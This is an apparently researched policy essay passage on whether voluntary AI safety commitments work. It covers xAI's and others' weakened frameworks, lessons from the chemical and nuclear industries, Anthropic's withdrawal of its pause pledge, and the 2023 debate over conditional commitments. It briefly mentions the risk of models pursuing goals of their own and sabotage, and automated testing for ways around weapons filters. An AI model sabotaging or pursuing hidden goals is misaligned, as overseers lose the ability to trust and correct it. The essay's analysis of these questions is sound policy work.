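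xAI's framework arrived late, and the company did not fully follow even the draft. It had committed to sharing evaluation results, but in July 2025 it released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the document in which developers normally report them. Stelling and colleagues add that Grok 4's performance on cybersecurity tests exceeded thresholds in the draft. The final version, published the following month, no longer contained those thresholds. xAI could say that a draft binds nobody. But the sequence shows how easily a company can avoid a breach when it controls both the model and the rule.

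Other companies have also changed their promises before they had to keep them. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause if their models approached specified danger levels. Anthropic published its reasons at length when it withdrew its pledge, but Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for the changes that xAI and Google DeepMind made. A company that weakens a promise before having to keep it never technically breaks it, so researchers who only check compliance with the current text will overlook the change.

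The institute's index covers much more than promises. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence collected up to 3 June 2026, and the institute averaged their grades. The results resemble those of the two earlier studies.

| Company | White House commitments (Wang and colleagues) | Safety framework (Stelling and colleagues) | Overall practice (Future of Life Institute) |
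|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | C+ |
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | C |
| Google / Google DeepMind | 77% | 20% | C |
| Meta | 67% | 21% | D+ |
| xAI | Did not sign | 16% | F |
| Mistral | Did not sign | No framework | F |

Anthropic and OpenAI rank highest in all three studies, which used different questions and different graders. This agreement is moderate evidence that the rankings are accurate. But all three studies rely mostly on what companies publish, so their results may favor the companies that publish the most.

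Small differences in the grades mean little. OpenAI's average of 2.28 earned it a C, down from a C+ six months earlier, but 2.3 would have kept it at a C+. The panel also had a point of view. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) noted that the panel included several prominent researchers and advocates with serious worries about advanced AI. A company can also get a bad grade without breaking a promise. DeepSeek got an F, but it never signed the Seoul commitments.

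Companies have said little in reply. Mistral told Axios that the index penalizes developers who release their weights, because their customers decide which safety controls to add. That objection is reasonable for some of the indicators, but it doesn't explain the missing framework. When a reporter asked xAI about the index's previous edition, the company sent what looked like an automated reply, "Legacy media lies", according to a news story carried by LexisNexis.

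None of these studies can show how the companies would have behaved if they had promised nothing. To find that out, researchers need similar companies that made no promise and measurements that don't come from the companies' own policy documents. Researchers had both for the American chemical industry in the 1990s.

### Responsible Care

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. By 1990 only 14% of Americans had a favourable opinion of the chemical industry, down from 30% a decade earlier, and in polls the public hardly distinguished one company from another. The industry's trade association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a set of ten principles and six codes that every member had to adopt.

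King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), describe a programme that looks much like a modern AI safety framework. Its codes contained more than 100 management practices but no required results. One code called for "ongoing reduction of wastes" and left each firm to decide how much. Firms assessed their own progress every year, the chief executive signed the assessment, and no outsider had to verify it. A board member of the association that ran the programme called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a firm that persistently ignored the codes, but it never did.

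King and Lenox used reports of toxic emissions that American factories had to file with the Environmental Protection Agency. They followed 3,606 plants from 1987 to 1996 and weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of the most dangerous counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of the mildest. Then they compared each plant with its peers:

relative emissions = actual emissions − emissions expected for a plant of that size, sector and year

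Firms were more likely to join Responsible Care if they were dirtier, larger or better known. That makes sense if firms join for protection, since such firms have the most to fear from regulators and campaigners. After joining, members reduced their relative emissions more slowly than non-members did. The whole industry cut its toxic emissions by nearly half over the period, so a member could truthfully have advertised great progress under the programme. But members were improving no faster than before it began, while the rest of the industry had sped up.

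King and Lenox suggest that membership hid poor performers, because outsiders found it harder to tell which firms deserved pressure when good and bad ones belonged to the same programme. The evidence that the programme did harm is weaker than the evidence that it failed to help. When the researchers compared each firm only with itself over time, the difference was no longer statistically significant, though that comparison relies on the few firms that joined or left during the period. Members may also have reported their early emissions more honestly, which would have made them look dirtier.

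*Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) studied 3,278 plants up to 2001, corrected for which firms chose to join, and also found the programme counter-productive. But a companion study, *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013), found that membership made accidents less likely. An explosion can destroy the owner's plant, while the neighbours bear most of the harm from routine emissions, so the firms seem to have kept the part of the promise that served their own interests.

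The industry did eventually change the programme. In response to Lenox's findings, it said it had replaced the old codes with a modern management system and added a compulsory security programme with third-party verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002).

### The nuclear industry's own inspectors

After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which was much stronger than Responsible Care would be a decade later. Every company that runs a commercial nuclear plant in the United States has belonged to INPO ever since.

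The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) sends teams into nuclear plants. The teams include experienced staff from other operators, more than 600 of whom took part in INPO's work in 2006. They judge each plant against standards that often exceed the legal requirements, then brief the company's chief executive and give the plant a numerical grade. INPO returns to check that the operator has fixed the problems. If the company resists, INPO's chief executive takes the matter to the company's chief executive and then to its board. INPO can ultimately suspend the company's membership, though its *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007) says that it has never needed to.

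By INPO's account, the typical plant of the early 1980s ran at 63% of its capacity and had six automatic emergency shutdowns a year. By 2007, the median plant ran at over 91%, and most plants had no such shutdowns. Radiation doses and industrial accident rates had fallen to a seventh of their former level. INPO can't take credit for all of this, because every operator joined, which left no comparison group, and the government regulated the same plants throughout. But *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) cites 1998 modelling from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that attributed fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output to INPO's work.

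Peer inspection has limits too. In December 1984 INPO found "clear evidence of declining performance" at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania and called the problems longstanding. The next year a government inspector saw an operator there dozing at the controls, according to a chronology by the campaign group Three Mile Island Alert. In 2002, after more than twenty years of INPO evaluations, the industry discovered serious damage to the reactor vessel's lid at Davis-Besse in Ohio. INPO blamed shortfalls in the plant's safety culture.

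Neither INPO nor the chemical association expelled any members, so punishment alone doesn't explain why INPO worked. The difference was that expulsion from INPO would have had more serious consequences. A chemical firm could leave its association and keep making chemicals, but a nuclear operator that lost its INPO membership would have trouble getting insurance. The industry's mutual insurer can also read INPO's evaluations. The threat of expulsion was serious enough that INPO didn't need to carry it out.

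INPO also had better information than the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The NRC's chair, Ho Nieh, told Camacho that INPO's process is "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". Operators accept the intrusion partly because the reports are confidential. The public therefore has to trust a process it can't see, which would be hard to get people to accept for AI.

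The nuclear and chemical industries had both learned that one company's disaster can ruin everyone's reputation, but in the chemical industry this wasn't enough. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, points out that when the cost of failure falls on a whole industry, each firm is tempted to leave the effort to the others. That temptation is weaker among a few dozen nuclear operators, who can watch one another, than among well over a hundred chemical companies. For many years regulation also limited competition between electricity companies, so they could share safety improvements without losing business to rivals. Safety also makes reactors more profitable, because even a simple emergency shutdown costs roughly $10 million.

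Finally, INPO had the backing of a regulator, the NRC, that could shut a plant down. King and Lenox report that INPO twice gave the NRC its assessment of a plant, and that in one case the NRC ordered a shutdown. The GAO, Congress's auditor, found no evidence that the NRC was using INPO's evaluations in place of its own inspections. When the commission on the 2010 BP oil spill considered a similar body for offshore drilling, its co-chairman, Bill Reilly, said the new body would supplement strong federal regulation (Claims Journal, 2010).

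On most of these points, the AI commitments so far resemble Responsible Care. Companies mostly set their own targets and assess themselves, and no US agency licenses their models. A company that left the Frontier Model Forum would lose nothing comparable to a reactor's insurance. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit outside evaluators, which would bring them a little closer to INPO. There are also few frontier companies, and since the hacking incidents of 2026 each has reason to fear another's mistakes. But they compete fiercely, and a developer can lose customers if a safety measure delays its model, a risk that reactor operators don't take by running their plants well.

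Even INPO may have trouble keeping its influence over the nuclear industry. In 2026 the Department of Energy was running a pilot programme with nine companies developing new kinds of reactor, many of them start-ups with Silicon Valley backgrounds. Only one had joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers. Some of the others told Camacho that they might join later, and one adviser said it was too early to commit before knowing how the NRC would oversee small reactors. Meanwhile the NRC plans to inspect existing plants less often, which Nieh has justified by citing the industry's strong safety culture. Reducing inspections for that reason is risky if INPO's success depended on the backing of a regulator.

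## Why did Anthropic withdraw its promise to pause?

In September 2023, Anthropic promised to stop building more capable models if its safeguards fell too far behind. It withdrew the promise on 24 February 2026, having never had to pause under it. The company explained its reasons at length and several employees argued about them in public, which makes this the best-documented case of an incentive affecting a safety commitment.

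### The pledge and its escape clause

The first version of the RSP organized its safeguards into ascending AI Safety Levels (ASLs). In a passage Mowshowitz reproduces, Anthropic wrote that by following this system it would "commit to pause the scaling" or withhold models from release if its safety procedures fell behind. Anthropic made this promise before it had defined all the levels. It described the lower ones in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely blank, as it later acknowledged, hoping to fill them in once it knew more.

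The promise also had an exception, and *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, traces how it grew. In 2023 Anthropic allowed itself to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency". Its example was an imminent global catastrophe that AI could help to stop, caused by a "clearly bad actor" scaling recklessly.

In the second version, from October 2024, the exception no longer required a bad actor or an emergency. Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections and in a way that seriously endangered the world. The reasoning was that Anthropic would then be adding little to the danger. If it did lower them, it would have to acknowledge how high the overall risk was and press the US government to regulate.

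This was a big change, because a careless rival is much more likely than an imminent catastrophe caused by a villain. But Anthropic's public description of the policy hardly changed. *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) included the phrase "maintaining our commitment not to train or deploy models" without adequate safeguards, and the first sentence of *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) contained nearly the same words.

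### What staff and outsiders took it to mean

Some employees defended the pledge as firm. When a critic complained that the RSP did not make clear when Anthropic would pause, Evan Hubinger, a senior employee, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and that the critic evidently hadn't read it. Oliver Habryka, a prominent critic of the company, recalls employees telling him more than a dozen times that the RSP bound them to the mast, like Odysseus sailing past the Sirens. He says they also told him that Anthropic was ready to pause if it could not protect its models from state-backed hackers.

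Hubinger said after the withdrawal that he had meant only that the lines were clear, and had never claimed that Anthropic couldn't move them. Habryka's conversations were private, so nobody can check them, but Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, largely supports Habryka's account. Thomas conceded that much of the original text, and many employees' statements in 2023 and 2024, "presented a much more ironclad view of these commitments" than the company now holds. He said this showed poor judgement and included himself among those at fault.

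Holden Karnofsky had always read the policy more loosely, and even Habryka accepts that he was consistent. Karnofsky worked with METR on the original idea in 2023, joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and led the rewrite. He wrote on the day the new version was published that a long voluntary pause was never a core goal. He had hoped that safety frameworks would push companies to build safeguards, give governments something to turn into law, and spread agreement about the risks. METR had also recommended an escape clause when it first described the idea.

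The text left room for both interpretations, but Anthropic benefited from the stricter one, which helped the company recruit worried researchers and answer critics. Williams and Freund say that Anthropic failed to correct it.

### What the policy changed inside the company

Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, so he has a large financial interest in the company's success. His account is still useful, partly because he describes several failures.

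He counts resistance to jailbreaks as a partial success. Anthropic's researchers prioritised classifiers that block help with chemical and biological weapons largely because the RSP required strong defences. Engineers also had to fit the classifiers into the systems that serve customers and keep those systems fast and cheap. Other staff had to deal with customers whose legitimate questions were blocked, judge requests for exemptions, and get the partners that sell Anthropic's models to run the same classifiers.

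These people worked in different departments with different priorities. Karnofsky thinks that without a company-wide requirement, only some of them would have cared, and the defences would have been weak. The RSP gave them a common goal and a senior official to settle disputes. He is confident that Anthropic would not have reached the same level of protection without something very similar, but he is unsure whether the result was worth the effort.

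The policy led Anthropic to expand its security work, which Karnofsky thinks was good. But the work concentrated on a few measures, especially limits on how fast data can leave the company's network, which would slow the theft of model weights. Staff also disagreed about what the ASL-3 security standard required. One interpretation was achievable but not very ambitious, and Karnofsky thinks a more ambitious one was out of reach.

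The main problem was the RSP's higher thresholds, which most people understood to require protection against state-backed theft. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that its models would reach them within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to build such defences in that time without pausing development, perhaps for years, or restricting the models so severely that the effect would be similar. Anthropic cited the research institute RAND, which had judged the highest security standard in its own report "currently not possible" and likely to need government help.

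### Why a company might avoid declaring a threshold

Under the old policy, if Anthropic found that a model had crossed a threshold, it had to build the matching safeguards, or pause if it could not.

Tests rarely showed clearly whether a model was dangerous. By early 2026 Anthropic's models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low. But passing these tests does not prove that a model could help a novice make a weapon. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, and the results were ambiguous. By the time such a trial ends, the company also has more powerful models than the one tested. Someone therefore has to judge the risk, and under the RSP that was Anthropic, which would also have to pay for the safeguards.

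A small calculation shows why their cost affects the judgement. Let p be the probability, in the company's opinion, that its model has crossed the threshold. Let L be the harm the company would expect, and care about, if it ran such a model without the extra safeguards. Declaring the threshold crossed costs D, whether or not the model has really crossed it. If the safeguards work, the company should declare when pL is greater than D, or:

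p > D / L

Suppose, with invented numbers, that L is 100. If the safeguards cost 5, the company will declare as soon as it thinks there is more than a 5% chance that the model has crossed the threshold. If declaring means a long pause that costs 80, it will wait until it is 80% sure. If the evidence put the probability at 40%, the same company could honestly declare in the first case and stay silent in the second.

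In May 2025, Anthropic acted on a suspicion because it could do so without giving up much. It could not rule out that a model had reached the threshold for biological weapons, so it put the ASL-3 safeguards in place. Karnofsky wrote that more than nine months later, the company still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

He worried more about cases where a pause would be expensive. The prospect of a pause can influence the company's final judgement, which tests it runs and how its staff write up the results, because they are trying to show compliance when they should be describing the danger. It can also influence the rules. Anthropic admitted that it could have defined the missing ASL-4 and ASL-5 safeguards so that they were easy to meet, but said this would have undermined the intended spirit of the policy. One purpose of the thresholds was to alert the world when models became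 dangerous, but if crossing one would force a long pause, the company has a reason not to report it.

It is hard to tell whether this ever changed a decision. The closest thing to a test came in February 2026, over a threshold for models that could fully replace an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. If a model crossed it, the company had to publish a case that it had dealt with the risk of models pursuing goals of their own. On 10 February Anthropic concluded that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed the threshold. But it found the judgement uncomfortably subjective, so it published a report on the risk of sabotage anyway, which involved much of the work that crossing the threshold would have required. Two weeks later it abolished the threshold.

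### What replaced the pledge

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) rests on an argument about competition. The danger to society depends on what every developer does, so if a careful company stops while others continue, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Anthropic conceded that this situation had not yet arisen. It now separates what it will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

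| If a model can... | Anthropic alone will... | The whole industry should... |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic training to make known kinds of chemical or biological weapon | Keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | Make a strong argument that individuals and small teams are not significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Help expert teams to make new and far deadlier ones | Extend protections of that strength to more uses, and advise policymakers | Make the same argument for well-resourced attackers, probably with security close to RAND's second-highest level |
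| Automate or dramatically speed up AI research | Pursue ambitious security projects, monitor all its important development work, and publish findings for outside review | Make the argument for state-backed attackers, the company's own insiders and the models themselves |

The right-hand column contains much of what Anthropic used to require of itself. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic used to start with strong safeguards that it could lower if competitors didn't match them, whereas it now starts with weaker ones that it will raise if competitors raise theirs or if it has a clear lead. Anthropic did not weaken any safeguard already in use.

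Two new kinds of document are meant to make up for the withdrawn pledge. One is the Risk Report, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months and which must cover its public models and any internal ones that pose significantly greater risks. In it, Anthropic explains why it thinks the benefits justify the danger. If the company goes ahead with a risky model partly because rivals' models are just as dangerous, it has to say so, and its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report. An outside review is required only if a report covers a model that can dramatically accelerate research and leaves out information that a safety researcher would need.

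The Frontier Safety Roadmap is a list of goals, with target dates, for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. The goals are "not hard commitments", but Anthropic publicly grades its progress and says it will try not to weaken goals simply because it is failing to reach them.

Anthropic still makes a limited promise to delay, in an appendix about competitors. If it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that nobody else will soon have one, it will hold back until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained. It will also delay if all its serious competitors can make that argument and it can't. If just one rival adopts a better safeguard at a reasonable cost, Anthropic will try to match it but won't necessarily wait. The appendix contains no promise for a close race with at least one careless competitor, which is the situation the rewrite was designed for.

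### Revisions since

The change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) covers nine versions in under three years. Anthropic still listed the last one as current on 2 December 2026.

| Version | In effect from | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | Introduced the safety levels and the pause pledge |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | Widened the escape clause; allowed six months between full rounds of testing instead of three |
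| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | Added and split some thresholds; dropped a promise to define tests for the next level in advance |
| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | Excluded sophisticated insiders from the ASL-3 security standard |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Dropped the pause pledge; introduced Risk Reports and the Roadmap |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Clarified the threshold for automating AI research; stated that Anthropic may still choose to pause |
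| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | Let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Redefined the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Revised the research threshold again; limited fully unredacted reports to a group of at least 200 employees |

Anthropic released versions 2.1 and 2.2 within weeks of the ASL-3 safeguards taking effect. It gave technical reasons for each change, some of them persuasive, but Mowshowitz's complaint that requirements changed "when inconvenient" is understandable.

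The May 2026 revision is harder to classify because it requires a more capable model but allows for a less deadly weapon. Previously, a model crossed the threshold if it could significantly help a moderately resourced team make a weapon far deadlier than COVID-19. Now it must be able to replace one of the few hundred specialists in the world whom such a project would otherwise need to recruit, and the weapon only has to be about as deadly as COVID-19.

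The July revision narrowed the research threshold, which had been based on whether AI had doubled the pace of AI progress. Anthropic decided that the threshold is not met if overall progress is steady or slowing, even if progress would be dramatically slower without AI. The company wants to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, and admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". Anthropic also defines and judges the threshold by itself, so the old incentive has not completely disappeared, but crossing the threshold now leads mainly to more work and more disclosure.

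In November, just before its IPO, Anthropic activated part of the RSP, according to a Financial Times story summarised in Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026). This drew attention to danger at an awkward time, which fits Karnofsky's expectation that a company will be franker about risk when being frank does not force it to stop.

### Did Anthropic break a promise?

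Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, denied that the company had made a U-turn. It had always called the RSP a living document, and the escape clause made every safeguard conditional in principle. Karnofsky said he had seen few specific examples of people making important plans because of the pledge.

The critics were mostly not asking Anthropic to keep it. Habryka called the old policy "obviously unworkable" and thought that abandoning it was right, but he wanted the company to answer for having made the promise. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI risk, listed what he thought Anthropic had gained from it. The company had used it to dismiss critics, to hire people who worried about safety, and to argue for voluntary commitments when governments were more open to strict rules. Thomas accepted that it had played some part in hiring. On regulation he disagreed, saying that Anthropic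 had hoped to show that such rules worked so that governments would adopt them. (Whether advocates should have asked for something else in 2023 is a separate argument.)

It seems fair to call this a broken promise, even though the policy's wording permitted the change. Habryka recalls that people who expected Anthropic to use its right to revise the policy were often dismissed and insulted, and they turned out to be right. To its credit, Anthropic announced the change before it needed the exception. Mowshowitz, otherwise a harsh critic of the episode, acknowledges this, but he now treats anything the company calls a commitment as a statement of intent.

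Williams and Freund feared that rivals would take the rewrite as permission to weaken their own policies, because many companies had copied the original. The evidence so far doesn't show that Anthropic started a trend. OpenAI had already added its escape clause in 2025, and xAI and Google DeepMind had loosened their wording that year too. Karnofsky replied that no frontier company was going to pause for long on its own, so regulators were better off knowing it.

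The new documents also rely heavily on Anthropic grading itself. It sets the goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists ways its reasoning might be wrong, but it also includes a review of the assessment, written by Anthropic's own model, Claude. The company says that no established organisation exists to do full outside reviews. Williams and Freund reply that Anthropic could help create one by promising to be a customer. The April change, which lets the Trust call for a review, partly answers this objection, and the outside evaluators Anthropic has since admitted may answer more of it.

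Chris Painter of METR warned that without a fixed threshold, which can work as a tripwire, the danger may rise gradually and never reach a moment that alarms anyone. A Risk Report can record each increase without preventing the next one.

Williams and Freund began with a "rather negative" view of version 3.0 and became more positive as they studied it. They compared three options. Anthropic could keep the pledge and honour it, falling behind its competitors. It could keep the pledge and use the escape clause when the time came, which would give it a reason to understate how much risk it was adding. Or it could drop the pledge openly and offer more information in exchange, which they preferred. They had never thought a pause likely, so they felt they were losing little, and no other company was explaining its decisions about internal models in this way. They still thought Anthropic could have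 promised more with little sacrifice, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or a board vote before releasing very capable models.

### A pause without a pledge

On 30 November 2026, nine months after Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause, Amodei announced that the company had stopped the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security work could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Anthropic's shares rose on the news, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026).

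In February Karnofsky had predicted that a unilateral pause would make Anthropic look "deluded and over-alarmist" and help its competitors raise money and recruit. The market's reaction suggests he was too pessimistic, at least about a pause of this kind. But the summer's hacking incidents had changed the political mood, and one day's share price is weak evidence of how much the pause will eventually hurt the company. Anthropic also held back only releases, and in the same essay Amodei called a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", though he said the company would stop if it ever concluded that safe AI was impossible.

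Mowshowitz had promised in the spring to publicly admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever made a real sacrifice by pausing for a long time. It is too early to say whether he will have to. But the episode shows that a company can act cautiously without having promised to. The disadvantage for everyone else is that Anthropic can end the pause whenever it likes, without meeting any condition it set in advance.

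### Targets that a company can afford

Karnofsky concluded that a public target works best if it is ambitious, achievable and clearly worth achieving. Anthropic's experience fits this fairly well. The target for resisting jailbreaks was difficult but possible, and the company met it. The security target was unclear, and the results were mixed. The targets for the highest levels were out of reach, which gave staff a reason to argue that the models weren't dangerous yet. In the earlier model of promising, setting an achievable target lowers c, what the company gives up by keeping its word, until it is less than what the company would lose by breaking it.

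The Roadmap follows this principle, and its early results are encouraging. By April Anthropic had met two easy goals, launching some research projects and finishing an internal report. A third, harder goal was to build an automated system that could find at least as many ways around its weapons filters as all the outsiders in its bug bounty programme. Anthropic had only "moderate confidence" of succeeding by January 2027, but it finished in October 2026 after comparing the system with almost five months of bounty results, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*. The company has since added a policy framework on the pace of AI development, due on 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

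The jailbreak target was achievable, but a launch also depended on it. Anthropic had hoped the RSP would make safeguards a requirement for training and releasing new models, and while the pledge stood, missing the ASL-3 standard could have delayed a product. Missing a Roadmap goal only embarrasses the company. So the best evidence that achievable targets work comes from a period when Anthropic had a stronger reason to meet them. Karnofsky acknowledges that the Roadmap may be weaker, and some of his colleagues have raised the same question.

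Achievable targets also can't guarantee safety, because a dangerous model may need safeguards that one company can't put in place alone. Anthropic's industry-wide recommendations largely describe the gap between what one company can do and what safety may require. Anthropic wrote that the best way to carry out the recommendations would probably be for third parties to oversee every frontier developer and decide whose safety arguments are good enough.

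Williams and Freund pointed out that, by its own logic, Anthropic should have been campaigning much harder for regulation if no company can maintain these safeguards alone and only strong regulation can make every company adopt them. In February it blamed an anti-regulatory political climate for the failure of its original plan. A company of its size and prominence can help change that climate, and by November Amodei was at least proposing a federal law.

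## Did safety advocates ask for the wrong thing in 2023?

If regulation is the only way to make every company adopt strong safeguards, the advocates who spent 2023 seeking promises from companies may have asked the wrong people. They could have asked governments to limit the training of more powerful models immediately, regardless of test results, instead of asking companies to test their models and stop if the results were bad enough.

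The direct request usually meant a cap on the computing power used to train a model. A regulator can estimate how many arithmetic operations a training run takes from the hardware and the length of the run. For example, 10,000 chips that each perform 400 trillion useful operations a second would complete about 3.5 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days. A law could forbid any training run above a chosen number of operations, so nobody would have to prove that a particular model was dangerous.

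But a cap on computing limits danger only indirectly. Suppose better methods cut the computing needed for a given level of ability to a third of the previous year's amount each year. After two years a developer could reach that level with a ninth of the computing, so the regulator would have to keep lowering the cap. A cap also blocks large models that are harmless. A conditional commitment avoids this problem, but it depends on tests that can identify dangerous models.

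### The case for conditional commitments

METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), the post that introduced the idea, was meant for both people who wanted a moratorium and people who thought it was too early to worry. The two groups didn't have to agree on how dangerous AI would become, because companies would stop if tests found dangerous abilities and carry on otherwise, provided the tests were accurate enough.

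METR also saw the policies as practice for regulation. Companies would try tests and safeguards, outsiders would criticise them, and governments would later have working procedures to build on and experienced people to hire. METR expected outsiders to demand higher standards than companies set for themselves. It edited the post a month later, after readers worried that METR might seem to prefer these policies to regulation, or to an immediate pause if the world could reliably enforce one.

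Karnofsky supported the compromise even though he would have preferred a pause. In *We're Not Ready* (2023), he put the risk of a world run by misaligned AI at 10% to 90% if companies developed advanced AI soon on the current path. If everyone shared his views, he wrote, governments would halt work on more capable general AI worldwide, perhaps for decades, including work on the chips and algorithms most useful for building it.

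He feared that campaigning for this would produce something much weaker. If only some countries paused, researchers might move to the others. If a ban covered only large training runs, companies could keep improving chips and algorithms, and progress might be extraordinarily fast once the ban ended. He still thought an American moratorium above a computing threshold would "probably" be good if the public broadly supported it, though he had very little confidence in that judgement. He expected harm from a pause imposed by executive order, with patchy enforcement and a good chance of reversal by the next president.

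A conditional commitment could also attract people who thought the danger was remote, who expected safety research to keep up, or who cared most about America's lead. Once they accepted that some discovery would justify a pause, they could argue about which one. Karnofsky saw little risk that this would displace stricter laws. He expected politicians who wanted to go further than companies to treat the companies' policies as a minimum. If politicians didn't want to go further, an industry standard that included conditional pauses would be a major improvement on having none.

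Evan Hubinger, who had helped draft Anthropic's policy, welcomed the campaign for a pause but complained in *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023) that it had no coherent policy position. He thought RSPs gave the public something concrete to support. Paul Christiano, whom METR credited with much of the idea, argued in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023) that even early policies like Anthropic's made a pause more likely, since a company might fail to build its safeguards in time. He didn't consider them a substitute for regulation either. So the two sides largely agreed that governments would have to act, but not on what to ask for first.

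### What the critics expected

In *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong* (2023), Siméon Campos argued that RSPs lacked basic parts of risk management and allowed companies to oversell what they were doing. He wanted advocates to start from established risk management instead. Two years later, SaferAI, the nonprofit he founded, gave company frameworks low scores, which support his complaint, although SaferAI chose the criteria.

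Oliver Habryka and Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, discussed the policies in *What's up with "Responsible Scaling Policies"?* (2023). Both disliked the name, which implied that a company could scale up responsibly. They preferred "conditional pause commitments", in which a company would say when it would stop and when it would resume. Both also called Anthropic's policy an IOU, because it left the most important decisions for later.

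The more optimistic speaker gave Anthropic about a 60% chance of working out tests and some specific safeguards for its ASL-4 level within two years, provided that no model reached ASL-3 first. The other roughly agreed, but worried about the remaining 40%, in which the policy would persuade people to "get off of Anthropic's back" without ever becoming serious. A model triggered the ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, so the forecast's condition was not met. But Anthropic had not described ASL-4 in much detail by the time it withdrew its pledge in 2026.

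The sceptic's other fear was that companies would capture the whole field of AI safety. The sceptic estimated that most people working in it were already employed by the companies. Critics who waited to see whether the promises were serious might find that too many of their colleagues needed to stay on good terms with the companies. The sceptic also thought that a safety test could become a licence to continue, since a company with billions of dollars at stake would work very hard to pass it.

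The critics were largely right about the companies. Anthropic found it difficult to judge its own thresholds and dropped the pledge before having to keep it. But this doesn't show that governments would have agreed to limit training if more people had asked them to.

### The argument resumes in 2026

Habryka returned to the question in the comments under Karnofsky's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), which explained why Anthropic had dropped the pledge, and concluded that "if-then commitments are dead." He recalled that in 2023 he and others had wanted to tell policymakers that AI was already advancing too fast and ask them to limit the computing power used for training. Instead, he said, most of the field's resources had gone to conditional commitments. METR and Apollo Research, another organisation that tests AI models, would supply the tests, and people inside companies and governments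 would write the promises that depended on them.

He also said that no company or country had signed up to such commitments. That is too strong, because METR had found conditions for halting deployment in most companies' frameworks. But the company with the best-known commitment had just given it up, and regretted how it had written that commitment.

Karnofsky agreed that political support had fallen well short of what he had hoped for, and that some of the founding hopes for RSPs now looked untenable. But he thought the lack of support was an even stronger argument against campaigning for an immediate pause. He had seen almost no interest in limiting the size of training runs. The computing thresholds he had seen only required companies to report their activities, but he credited testing for dangerous abilities and adding safeguards to match with changing how companies behaved and preparing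 the way for much of the law that had passed.

Karnofsky also thought a global pause in 2023 would have come too early. In his view, it would have prevented almost no more catastrophic risk than a pause at around the point where the original RSP called for one, and it would have kept researchers from studying more capable models.

Habryka replied that he had meant any rule that would begin to slow development straight away, not a sudden pause in 2023. His examples were legal liability for harm, a moratorium on new data centres, a tax on chips and extensive compulsory audits. He pointed to SB 1047, a California bill that would have introduced liability, and to calls by Bernie Sanders and others for a data centre moratorium. He described the progress as "not great, but also not terrible". Karnofsky found the comparison between RSPs and such rules much less clear-cut than one between RSPs and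 an immediate pause, and didn't pursue the argument further.

SB 1047 doesn't fit either account neatly. As Habryka said, the bill would have made it easier to hold developers responsible for catastrophic harm. But it would also have required them to write safety protocols and test their models, much like a compulsory RSP.

Hubinger, an Anthropic employee, now said that people should put less weight on the theory behind RSPs, because it relied on governments turning these policies into regulation, which he considered extremely unlikely. His colleague Sam Bowman conceded, in a post that Mowshowitz reproduces, "We misjudged what the environment would look like at this point". Neither said that asking for direct limits would have worked better.

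### How much talent did the first request use up?

The two requests were compatible in principle. Karnofsky wrote in 2023 that he didn't want to be even a small obstacle to a pause if support for one appeared. But the requests competed for the field's limited money, people and access to politicians.

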